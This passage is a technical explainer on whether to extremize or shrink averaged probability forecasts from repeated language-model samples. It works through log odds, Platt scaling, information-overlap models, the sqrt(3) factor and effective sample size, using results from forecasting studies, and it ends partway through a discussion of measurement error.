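# Should averaged samples from one AI model be made more extreme or less extreme?

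## The aggregate and the correction applied to it

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so asking it the same question ten times can produce ten different answers. Combining the answers usually gives a more accurate result than a single run, and many systems that forecast events with language models now do this. There is less agreement about what to do with the combined number afterwards. Research on human forecasters often recommends moving the average of several people's probabilities away from 50%, on the grounds that the average understates what the group knows. This advice may not carry over from several people to one model run ten times.

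A sample is one answer, or one stated probability, from one run of a model on a question. An aggregate combines several samples into a single answer or probability. Extremizing an aggregate moves it away from an anchor, usually 50%, toward 0% or 100%. Shrinking it, sometimes called anti-extremizing, moves it toward the anchor.

Suppose the samples average 0.70. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) make the average more extreme by multiplying its log odds by √3, a value Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed for combining forecasts. This raises 0.70 to about 0.81. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) halve the distance between 0.30 and any average above it, which lowers 0.70 to 0.50. Both groups report that their correction made their forecasts more accurate.

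### What the samples are

An aggregate of 0.70 can be an average forecast, a vote share, or an average stated confidence. A forecast is the simplest case. The model writes a probability for an event, such as a rate cut by June, in each of several runs, and the user averages the probabilities. If a question has a definite answer, such as a sum or a date, the user can count how many samples give each answer. Self-consistency is the practice of sampling several reasoned answers from one model and taking the most common one. That answer's vote share is the fraction of samples that give it, so seven samples out of ten make 0.70. The model can also write how likely each answer is to be right. This is its stated confidence (many papers say "verbalized confidence"), and the user can average that too.

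An average of sampled probabilities is easy to confuse with a vote share. Li and colleagues include self-consistency among the methods they compare with their own, but because their questions call for probabilities, they use the term for averaging the results of five runs of one prompt. A vote share is the fraction of samples that give a particular answer. No individual sample contains that number, and answers with a 70% share are not guaranteed to be right 70% of the time.

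Samples from one model differ partly because the model chooses each word with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which research agents first assemble a file of evidence on a planned merger. A forecasting model then makes five separate forecasts from that same file at a low temperature of 0.2, and the system takes the median.

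Agents that run their own web searches diverge more, because different queries return different evidence. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes five runs of one agent forecasting whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. All five started at 0.50 and ended with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.20. In one run, the agent worked out that the site used static map images, which take years to update, and finished at 0.28. It missed this in the other four runs, and the name did not appear in time. Alur and colleagues, whose agents also search independently, attribute the instability of single runs to missed facts, overreliance on a wrong base rate (how often events of a given kind happen) and randomness.

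### Averages and scores

Much of the mathematics uses log odds. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 0.85 at 70%, 2.94 at 95%, and negative below 50%. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. The scale also stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or 1, so the step from 0.95 to 0.99 is about twice as long as the step from 0.50 to 0.70.

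Five samples of 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95 have an arithmetic mean (the sum divided by five) of 0.70 and a median (the middle value) of 0.65. Converting each to log odds, averaging, and converting back gives 0.74. The choice of average changes the result by several percentage points before any correction, and a multiplier that suits the arithmetic mean may be too strong for the mean of log odds. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains part of the gap. Because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, random error near the ends pushes the arithmetic mean toward 50%. The median does not have this bias, and arguably neither does the mean of log odds.

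The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Averaging helps under this score. For example, a forecaster who answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time scores 0.50 on average, whatever happens, while the average of those answers scores 0.25. On 498 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues measured 0.1182 for a single run, 0.1140 for the mean of ten and 0.1138 for the median of ten. For their system, using ten runs instead of one mattered much more than the choice between mean and median.

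Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful, because someone who gives every question the base rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

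If a fraction q of the questions with forecast p resolve Yes, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the forecast, so a correction helps if it moves the forecast closer to q. Among questions with an aggregate of 0.70, moving the forecast to 0.81 lowers the score if more than about 76% of them resolve Yes, and moving it to 0.50 lowers the score if fewer than 60% do. Between those percentages, both corrections make the score worse.

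### Slope, intercept and anchor

Most of the corrections in this literature are cases of Platt scaling:

new log odds = slope × old log odds + intercept

The correction slope multiplies the aggregate's log odds. With no intercept, a slope above 1 extremizes the aggregate away from 50%, a slope below 1 shrinks it toward 50%, and a slope of 1 leaves it unchanged. A user can fix the slope and intercept in advance or fit them to the outcomes of past questions. An aggregate of 0.70 has log odds of 0.847. With no intercept, a slope of √3 (about 1.73) raises the log odds to 1.468, a probability of 0.81, and a slope of 0.562 lowers them to 0.476, a probability of 0.62.

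That second slope comes from Li and colleagues, who fitted it to their own forecasts on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Their fit also had an intercept of −0.508, which has a large effect. With it, 0.70 becomes 0.49. The correction leaves one forecast unchanged and moves every other forecast toward it. Setting the new log odds equal to the old gives that forecast's log odds as intercept / (1 − slope), here −1.16, or a probability of 0.24. Of the 250 questions, 23.2% resolved Yes. On a second set of 231 questions, where 35.5% resolved Yes, their fitted slope of 0.379 and intercept of −0.408 leave 0.34 unchanged. Both fits were chosen only to minimize the Brier score, yet in each case the unchanged forecast is within two percentage points of the base rate, the share of questions that resolved Yes.

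A correction moves the aggregate toward or away from an anchor, which can be 50% or the base rate, so "extremize" and "shrink" are unclear unless the anchor is specified. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, use the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30% when measured from that base rate, but less extreme when measured from 50%. They therefore define a correction as extremizing only if it moves the average further from the base rate and keeps it on the same side. Satopää and Ungar (2015) likewise extremize away from the marginal mean, the average outcome before any forecaster's evidence comes in. A later paper, *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, describes extremizing loosely as moving toward the nearer of 0 and 1, and more precisely as moving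 away from a prior probability.

This matters in practice for language models because most questions in common test sets resolve No. In Turtel and colleagues' evaluation set, 28.5% resolved Yes. When a forecast lies between the base rate and 50%, moving it toward one moves it away from the other. The table applies four corrections to four aggregates. The last column uses the rule that halves a forecast's distance from 0.30 if the forecast is above 0.30, and keeps four fifths of that distance if it is below.

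| Aggregate | Slope √3, no intercept | Slope 0.562, no intercept | Slope 0.562, intercept −0.508 | Distance rule, anchor 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

In the row for 0.40, the two corrections nearly agree, since extremizing from 50% gives 0.33 and shrinking toward 0.30 gives 0.35. Above 50%, extremizing raises the forecast and shrinking lowers it. A good average result for either correction may therefore come mostly from questions on which both would have lowered the forecast, and it is little help in deciding how to correct a forecast of 0.70.

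### Three faults that a correction can address

*Bias, Information, Noise*, a study of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, separates the ways a forecast can go wrong. Turtel and colleagues apply the same division to language models. This division helps here because the correction uses a single slope, while a poor aggregate can have different kinds of faults, some of which can require a slope above 1 and others a slope below 1.

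Noise is the scatter among samples that has nothing to do with the outcome. Drawing more samples reduces it directly, and *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. The noise that remains can justify either extremizing or shrinking. Random error near 0% and 100% pulls the arithmetic mean toward 50%, which is a reason to extremize a little. But when a handful of samples disagree widely, an aggregate may be far from 50% by chance, which is a reason to shrink it. Murphy defines a shrinkage correction that multiplies the mean log odds by a factor that starts at 1 and falls, down to a floor, as the spread among the samples grows.

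Averaging has a separate fault when no single sample holds all the evidence. If two forecasters have different reasons to expect the same event, someone who knew both sets of reasons could be more confident than either of them, but the average of their probabilities can never exceed the higher one. Extremizing is meant to correct for this, and the size of the correction needed depends on how the samples were produced. The merger system needs no such correction because all five samples draw on one file. In the WorldAtlas case the evidence was split across samples, but a slope of √3 would still have made the forecast worse, raising the mean from 0.57 to 0.62 on a question that resolved No. A slope like this uses only the aggregate probability and can only strengthen the side the aggregate already favors. It also leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so it cannot make a system better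 at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

The remaining fault is systematic over- or underconfidence, which averaging can't remove because every sample shares it. The underconfident form is hedging, or stating probabilities nearer 50% than the evidence warrants. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 0.60 where 0.85 would be right, and they suspect that training on human feedback causes the habit. Li and colleagues instead find overconfidence, concentrated on the Yes side of questions that usually resolve No. Both findings can be true of the models and questions studied, because this fault depends heavily on training. When Turtel and colleagues trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, further on resolved questions with a logarithmic scoring rule as the reward, its average calibration gap fell from 0.110 to 0.043. A slope chosen for the original model would have much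 less to correct in the retrained one.

Published work on language models takes three positions on the correction. Alur and colleagues recommend making the average more extreme. They hold that models hedge, and that a fixed slope of √3 corrects enough of this to be worth applying without any fitting. Li and colleagues hold that models expect too many events to happen, and recommend shrinking the average toward a probability near the base rate. The third position is to estimate the correction from outcomes and accept a slope of 1 if the outcomes support it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution, reporting that Platt scaling worsened the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 1.68%, while plain averaging of ten runs improved it by 6.57%.

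## Why averages of independent forecasters are made more extreme

The case for extremizing comes from research on groups of people. It is strongest when each person knows something the others do not. Bayes' theorem then gives the exact correction, which can be large.

### Adding up independent evidence

Suppose several forecasters start from the same prior, the probability they all give before seeing any evidence. Each then sees one private piece of evidence. The pieces are conditionally independent, which means that one forecaster's evidence would not help someone who already knew the outcome guess another's. The results of two medical tests that go wrong for unrelated reasons are an example.

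On the log-odds scale, each piece of evidence has a weight. The weight is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Bayes' theorem adds this weight to the prior:

individual log odds = prior log odds + weight of that forecaster's evidence

Because the pieces are conditionally independent, their weights add up. Someone who had seen all n pieces would start from the prior log odds and add n weights. Each weight equals that forecaster's log odds minus the prior log odds, so

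pooled log odds = sum of the individual log odds − (n − 1) × prior log odds

Every forecast already contains the prior, so the sum counts it n times, and the last term removes the surplus copies.

Suppose three forecasters share a prior of 0.50, and each gives 0.70 based on independent evidence. The prior log odds are 0 and each forecaster's evidence adds 0.847, so the pooled log odds are 2.54, a probability of 0.93. Any kind of average gives 0.70. That would be the right answer if the three had instead read the same report and drawn the same conclusion from it, because there would be only one piece of evidence to count. The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so nobody can tell from them alone which answer is right.

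The rule can also be written as taking the mean of the log odds and multiplying its distance from the prior by n, which is easier to compare with other corrections. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the mean of log odds as an average of the experts' evidence. Independent evidence should be summed, and multiplying the average by n gives the sum.

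The same forecasts can call for corrections in opposite directions, depending on the prior. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of a meteorologist who must tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. Three weather models give 10%, 25% and 70%, which average to 35%. If the models had independent evidence and the prior was 50%, the pooled forecast would be 8%, because two of the three forecasts would reflect evidence against a hit. With a prior of 10%, it would be 87.5%, because two forecasts would reflect evidence for a hit and the third would reflect no evidence either way. Real weather models share much of their data, so the governor should hear neither number.

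Real forecasters usually share some of their evidence, and a factor of n is then too strong.

### Noise and missing evidence

Noise in people's forecasts is a separate reason to extremize their average. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues attribute the underconfidence of averages to both this noise and missing evidence.

The noise pulls the average toward 0.5 because the probability scale ends at 0 and 1. Suppose the evidence warrants log odds of 2, a probability of 0.88, and two forecasters miss this by 1.5 in opposite directions. Their log odds are 0.5 and 3.5, or probabilities of 0.62 and 0.97. The errors cancel on the log-odds scale, but the mean of the two probabilities is 0.80, since one forecaster is 0.26 too low and the other only 0.09 too high. Applying a slope of about 1.46 to the log odds of that mean would restore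 0.88. If the evidence instead warrants 0.50, the same errors give probabilities of 0.18 and 0.82, which average to 0.50 and need no correction.

Averaging does not remove the caution that comes from missing evidence. A careful forecaster who has read one report out of ten rightly stays closer to 50%, because the other nine may point the other way. When ten such people have each read a different report, the group has read all ten, but their average forecast is still as cautious as that of someone who has read only one.

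Changing the type of average does not fix this. Baron and colleagues point out that missing evidence affects the arithmetic mean, the median and the mean of log odds, while noise does not affect the median. They show that one transformation can approximately remove both distortions, with different parameters for the mean and the median. In principle, if the median needs extremizing, missing evidence is the likely reason, and any further correction that the mean needs suggests noise. The distinction between missing evidence and noise also applies to repeated samples from one model, where noise can remain even if no sample has private evidence.

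If missing evidence is an important reason that averages are too moderate, averages from forecasters who share what they know should need less extremizing. The Good Judgment Project, a research study that began in 2011, recruited thousands of people to forecast international events. Each year it picked out the top 1% as "superforecasters", who worked in groups. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) reports that extremizing generally improved the project's averages, but that the average of a team of superforecasters often needed very little or none. Averages from forecasters who rated their own expertise more highly also seemed to need less. Both patterns fit the explanation but do not isolate it, since superforecasters differ from other people in skill as well as in how much they share.

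### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average that gives weight to two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated. The average stays too close to the base rate.

In an example from Satopää and colleagues, a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and each forecaster sees a single flip of it before giving the probability that it is two-headed. After heads the right answer is 2/3, and after tails it is 0. A forecaster who gives these answers is perfectly calibrated.

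If two forecasters see separate flips and both see heads, their average is 2/3, but the probability that the coin is two-headed given both flips is 4/5. If one sees heads and the other tails, their average is 1/3, although the coin is certainly fair. Both averages are too close to the base rate of 50%. If the two had seen the same flip, they would always agree and their average would stay calibrated, which is why the theorem requires distinct forecasts.

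An average of calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ cannot itself be calibrated. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its variance, so the average forecast's covariance with the outcome equals the mean of the individual variances. If the average forecast were calibrated, its variance would also equal that mean. But when the forecasts sometimes differ, the variance of their average is always lower than the mean of their variances.

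The same argument gives the size of the correction. On the probability scale, the best straight-line correction multiplies the average's distance from the base rate by the mean variance of the individual forecasts, divided by the variance of their average. For n forecasts with equal variances and a correlation of c between each pair, this is

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

The factor is 1.5 for the two coin-watchers, whose forecasts have a correlation of 1/3. For ten forecasters, the factor is 2.7 if the correlation is 0.3 and 1.1 if the correlation is 0.9.

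*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) argues that averages and medians are underconfident because they reduce measurement error but do not pool the forecasters' evidence. Calibrated forecasters with more evidence move further from the base rate, so their forecasts vary more across questions. A forecast that used everyone's evidence would therefore vary at least as much as the most variable individual's. A weighted average never varies more than that, and the median also tends to reduce variance.

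According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, an average can give private evidence too little weight, so a common explanation for making averages more extreme, that they count shared evidence too many times, is not entirely accurate. In an equal average of ten forecasts, a fact that only one person knows has a tenth of the influence it had on that person's own forecast.

All of this assumes calibrated forecasters. If they are overconfident, averaging moves their forecasts toward the base rate when they disagree, which may correct the overconfidence partly, exactly or too much. The theorem then gives no reason to extremize.

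### How overlap sets the size of the correction

The direct way to choose a multiplier for the mean of the log odds is to fit it to outcomes, as Satopää, Baron and colleagues did in 2014 using logistic regression. Jaime Sevilla notes in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021) that they derived the multiplier in hindsight for a collection of geopolitical questions, and so risked fitting it to the peculiarities of those questions. Fitting a multiplier to outcomes also doesn't show why one group needs more correction than another.

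The partial-information model of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar treats all the evidence about an event as a pool of many small pieces, some positive and some negative. The event happens if the pieces sum to more than zero. Each forecaster sees a fraction δ of the pool, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of what they see in common. Each forecaster then calculates the probability that the whole pool sums to more than zero, given the pieces they have seen.

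The model uses probits in place of log odds. The probit of a probability p is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Like log odds, it is 0 at 50% and grows without limit toward 0% and 100%. For n forecasters, the best aggregate that anyone can make from the forecasts alone multiplies the mean probit by

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

Here γ measures how much separate evidence the group has, relative to one forecaster. It equals n if none of the forecasters' evidence overlaps and 1 if all of it does. The square roots account for the uncertainty that remains, which is smaller for the group than for any one member.

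Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and each has seen a fifth of the evidence (δ = 0.2). Their mean probit is 0.54, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71. The right correction to this average depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

| Overlap λ | Multiplier | Corrected aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.24 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 2.31 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.81 |
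| 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.72 |

The forecast in the top row is even more extreme than the 0.93 we get by adding the three forecasters' log odds. In this model the evidence partly decides the event, and three forecasters with no overlap together hold 60% of that evidence. When overlap is high, adding forecasters changes the multiplier little. With λ at 0.9, going from three forecasters to thirty raises it only from 1.08 to 1.12.

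These multipliers are the best available on average, but they can be wrong on a particular question. The ideal multiplier for the mean probit is the one that reproduces the forecast of an oracle who had everyone's evidence. It can be any number, even a negative one, which would move the aggregate to the other side of 50%. Satopää and colleagues prove that, except in degenerate cases, the ideal multiplier is more likely to be above 1 than below. A small push away from 50% is therefore more likely to help than hurt under the model's assumptions, which include calibrated forecasters and a prior of 50%.

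They tested the model on 44 superforecasters and 123 events, with an average of 24 forecasts per event. They set the correction by estimating δ and λ from the forecasts, without using the outcomes. Forecasts far from 50% suggest well-informed people, and forecasts close to each other suggest shared evidence. The arithmetic mean had a Brier score of 0.132, the mean of log odds 0.128, and the model's aggregate 0.123. So averaging log odds, without any extremizing, gave almost half of the improvement over the arithmetic mean. The test was small, and only 18.7% of the events happened. When most events don't happen, moving low forecasts further from 50% often helps whether or not the forecasters have separate evidence.

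### Where √3 comes from

The slope of √3 that Alur and colleagues use for language models comes from a worst-case analysis. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, consider someone who knows the prior and the forecasts, but not how the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They look for a correction that performs well even under the least favorable overlap that their assumptions allow. It has the form

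aggregate = prior + d × (average − prior)

and for n forecasters they set

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The formula gives a d of 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.42 for three, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten. As n grows, d approaches √3, or about 1.73, so using √3 for a handful of forecasters makes their average more extreme than the formula recommends.

The factor is a compromise between two extreme cases. In the first, the quantity to forecast is the sum of n independent numbers with mean zero, and each forecaster sees one of them. Each forecaster's best estimate is the number they saw, so the total is n times the average estimate, and the right factor is n. In the second, every forecaster sees the same number and already knows the answer, so the right factor is 1. The factor 2n / (n + 1) does equally well in both cases, and it approaches 2 as n grows. The full analysis covers many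 more arrangements of evidence and gives a slightly lower factor.

Neyman and Roughgarden measure how much a method reduces squared error compared with the prior, as a share of the reduction possible with all the evidence. For five forecasters, a plain average guarantees 34% of that reduction, and an extremized average guarantees 41%. But extremizing does worse when the forecasters all have the same evidence, because it corrects for differences in evidence that don't exist. A plain average of calibrated forecasts then achieves 100%, while extremizing by a factor of d achieves 1 − (d − 1)², or 46% at √3.

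The guarantee depends on a condition called projective substitutes, which roughly means that evidence has diminishing returns. More exactly, for any two groups of forecasters, announcing one more person's evidence to both must not make it harder for the first group to predict what the second believes. This excludes cases in which clues are informative only when combined. Suppose two people each see a different coin flip, and the event happens if the results differ. Each forecasts 50%, so no correction of their average can recover the answer they would reach by sharing what they saw.

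The proof also concerns forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth, and moves the average away from the prior on the quantity's own scale. With a prior of 0.50, applying a factor of √3 directly to probabilities would turn an average of 0.90 into an impossible 1.19. Forecasters avoid this by multiplying log odds instead, but the proof does not cover that step. Even for quantities, Neyman and Roughgarden show that no method can have a better guarantee when there are two forecasters, but do not show this for more than two.

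### The test on Metaculus questions

Sevilla tried the factor on log odds anyway, using 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The table gives Brier scores for five methods, both with more weight on recent forecasts and with equal weights. The extremized rows use the value of d that the formula gives for the number of people who answered each question.

| Method | Recent forecasts weighted more | Equal weights |
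|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Mean of log odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Mean of log odds, extremized from 50% | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Mean of log odds, extremized from 36% | 0.106 | 0.120 |

With an anchor of 50%, the formula's factor did as well as 1.55, which Sevilla chose in hindsight as roughly the best constant multiplier for the weighted forecasts. This is good evidence that the factor was a reasonable size for this group of people. Moving the anchor to 36%, the share of questions that resolved Yes, improved the weighted score by the same amount again. Nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, although Sevilla found weak evidence that it is stable over time. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than either change.

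Sevilla recommends the method tentatively and reports Neyman's own doubts about it. The meaning of the prior is unclear when the method is applied to log odds, and Neyman thinks data should ultimately determine the factor. In a comment on the post, Neyman also suspects that extremizing makes less sense the closer the forecasts are to each other, because close forecasts suggest overlapping evidence.

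Extremizing can also overshoot when forecasters see each other's numbers, as they often can on Metaculus. Suppose the three people who each gave 0.70 on independent evidence now share their forecasts. Each should move to 0.93, so the average should too. Applying the rule for independent evidence again would raise it to 0.9995. Real forecasters move only part of the way, and nobody knows how far, so the right factor lies somewhere between 1 and the value for independent evidence. Critics of extremizing argue that the factor then becomes a free parameter, which adds another way to make the aggregate worse. One critic repeatedly fitted the factor to the latest 100 Metaculus questions and used it on the next. Over about 200 recent questions, the result was almost indistinguishable from the median and from the mean of log odds.

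## What repeated samples from one model share

The rule for independent evidence works because each forecaster knows something the others do not. Ten runs of one model on one prompt all draw on the same training and text, and the randomness that makes their answers differ does not by itself add evidence about the event. The case for extremizing averages of people's forecasts may therefore not apply to repeated samples.

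### A shared signal plus noise

A simple model splits each sample into two parts:

log odds of one sample = g + noise

The signal g is the same in every run. It is the model's average log odds over infinitely many runs, and it depends on the question, the model and the evidence in the prompt. The noise changes from run to run and averages to zero.

More samples bring their mean closer to g, but they don't show whether g is right. If the model has overlooked a court ruling that makes the event impossible, a thousand samples only give a more precise estimate of the forecast it makes without accounting for the ruling.

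If a user knew g exactly, the right correction would depend only on how often events happen at each value of g. For example, when g corresponds to a probability of 0.70, no correction is needed if 70% of such events happen. The right slope is about √3 if 81% happen and about 0.58 if 62% happen. This slope is called the limiting slope, a. A user can estimate a from past outcomes but not from the number of samples.

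The mean of a few samples still contains noise, which calls for a smaller slope. Assuming normal distributions gives a rough formula for it, which is an approximation for illustration and not a published result. Let g vary across questions with mean 0 and variance t², and let the noise have variance s² and no connection with the outcome. The mean of n samples then has variance t² + s²/n across questions, of which only t² comes from g. The best estimate of g multiplies the mean by t² / (t² + s²/n), so

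slope ≈ a × t² / (t² + s²/n)

If t² is 1 and s² is 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 for one sample and 0.95 for ten. With a single sample of 0.90, g probably corresponds to about 0.81, because a sample that high is likely to be too high by chance. With ten samples that average 0.90 on the log-odds scale, g probably corresponds to about 0.89.

The formula puts the slope slightly too high, because the remaining uncertainty about g also moves the best forecast toward 50%. When a is 1, correcting for this lowers a slope of 0.67 to about 0.63 and a slope of 0.95 to about 0.94. If g is usually negative, as it should be when most events do not happen, noise is a reason to shrink the aggregate toward the average g rather than toward 50%.

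### How the slope changes with the number of samples

For calibrated forecasters with independent evidence and a prior of 50%, the right slope on the mean log odds is n. The table compares this slope with the one for repeated samples, again with t² = 1 and s² = 0.5.

| Number of samples or forecasters | Repeated samples, a = 1 | Repeated samples, a = 1.5 | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
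| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.43 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 100 |

In the column for a = 1.5, a single sample needs no correction, but the mean of ten needs a slope of 1.43, even though the samples contain no separate evidence. The signal is too close to 50%, and in a single sample the noise happens to offset this. Averaging removes most of the noise and leaves the underconfident signal. So an underconfident average of calibrated samples does not show that the samples contain different evidence, though a user could easily read the fitted slope that way.

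A better test is to fit the slope at several values of n. Someone could draw 50 samples on each of several hundred resolved questions, then fit a slope to the mean log odds of 1, 3, 10 and 50 of them. Under the signal-plus-noise model,

slope for n samples / slope for one sample ≈ n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r = t² / (t² + s²) is the correlation, across questions, between the log odds of two samples. The ratio can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.5 in the example. Measuring r takes only the samples, so a user can predict the curve before looking at any outcomes.

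If the slope rises well above this curve, the samples probably contain separate evidence. A slope that follows the curve is harder to interpret, because the slope can follow almost the same curve when each run sees only part of the evidence, which leaves g itself too close to 50%. Levelling off is also inconclusive, because agents that search separately still choose from a limited set of relevant documents. A more direct experiment would give one group of runs a fixed file of evidence and let another group search afresh on the same questions. A higher limiting slope in the second group would suggest that single runs had missed evidence.

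Such tests need many questions. With 250 questions and a t² of 1, the standard error of a fitted slope near 1 is about 0.17, which is small enough to reject a slope of 3 but too large to tell 0.86 from 0.95. Using the same questions at every n makes the slopes easier to compare, because chance variation in the outcomes then affects them all in much the same way.

### Scale compression and missing evidence

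One of the two reasons in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, noise on a bounded scale, also applies to repeated samples from one model. If the samples' log odds vary around g with variance s², the arithmetic mean of many sampled probabilities has log odds of about g / √(1 + πs²/8), which is closer to 0 and so pulls the probability toward 0.5. When s² is 0.5, multiplying those log odds by 1.09 recovers g. Drawing more samples does not remove this pull, but taking the median or averaging the log odds does.

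Compression is large enough to justify a slope of √3 only if the samples are very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 in log odds. On a question where g corresponds to 50%, about a third of the samples would fall below 9% or above 91%.

Samples in a working forecasting system seem to vary much less. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard identity that the squared error of an average equals the mean squared error of its members minus their variance around the average. In *AIA Forecaster*, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. If the first figure is typical of those ten runs, their variance was about 0.004, a standard deviation of 0.065 in probability. Around a forecast of 0.70, correcting the compression from that much noise takes a slope of only about 1.02. The same arithmetic implies that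 an unlimited number of runs would lower the ten-run Brier score by about another 0.0005. If the system's forecasts do need a slope of √3, nearly all of the reason must be something other than noise, such as hedging.

Missing evidence is a reason to extremize the average of repeated samples only if different runs have different evidence. If there are ten relevant reports and every run gets the same one, a cautious estimate is right because the other nine are missing. Extremizing the average would count that one report several times.

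Runs that search the web can retrieve different documents, and developers can split evidence among agents on purpose. Even with one fixed prompt, one run may recall a fact from training that the others miss. Some of the apparent noise between runs would then be evidence. Applying a slope to the average handles this poorly, as in the WorldAtlas example, because the average does not show which run found something useful.

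### The effective number of samples

Averaging removes only the errors that samples do not share. Survey statisticians have a measure for this, because several people from one household tell them less than the same number of people from different households. If the errors of n samples have a correlation of r between each pair, their average is as precise as the average of

effective number of samples = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

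samples with independent errors. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply this formula, which they credit to the statistician Kish, to repeated sampling from a language model. As n grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/r, and it reaches half of that ceiling at about 1/r samples. With r at 0.1, the ceiling is ten. The tenth sample then adds about 0.25 to the effective number and the hundredth adds about 0.008. With r at 0.5, ten samples are worth 1.8 and no number of samples is worth more than 2.

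The effective number measures how much averaging reduces error, but it does not give the correction slope. The same expression described the growth of the slope above, but there r was the correlation between the samples' log odds, and here it is the correlation between their errors. Two samples that always give the same answer have a correlation of 1 in both senses, whether or not the answer needs correcting.

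The correlation also depends on what stays fixed. Bay and Yearick analyzed records of 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama 3 models on two sets of mathematics problems. Across problems, the correlation between two attempts' correctness was 0.41 to 0.61, because attempts tend to succeed together on easy problems and fail together on hard ones. As a result, 10,000 attempts at each problem gave only about as much information about a model's accuracy on the whole set as two independent ones, and adding problems would improve the estimate far more than adding attempts.

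Within a single problem, however, attempts were almost uncorrelated. In a second set of records, a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems in each of five sessions. Its success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by hardly more than chance, and the remaining correlation within a problem was about 0.0007. This supports the signal-plus-noise model. Attempts at a given problem behave like independent draws around a fixed tendency, and almost all of their correlation comes from sharing that tendency.

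### Measurements on one model

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They did this three times for each of 6,075 real survey responses. About 96% of the variance in scores was between survey responses and 4% was between repeated calls. The standard deviation across the three calls was typically 2.2 points, compared with 16.2 points across the whole sample.

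The correlation between two calls was 0.958. From this, Graham and colleagues calculate that the average of three calls has a reliability of 0.985. Their formula comes from psychological testing and is equivalent to t² / (t² + s²/n). If probability forecasts were this repeatable, averaging infinitely many samples instead of using one would raise the correction slope by at most 4%.

These were optimism scores, not probabilities of events, and many prompts included the executive's own earlier answers, which probably made the calls more alike. The correlation also measures how repeatable the scores are, not how accurate. More calls to the same model would not close the gap between its average score of 56.6 and the executives' own average of 60.1.

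*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) measured shared errors more directly. Seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each judged ten times, at a temperature of 0.7, whether proposed answers to reasoning questions matched the correct ones. Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlations between repeated judgments separately for right and wrong answers, so the true label could not inflate them.

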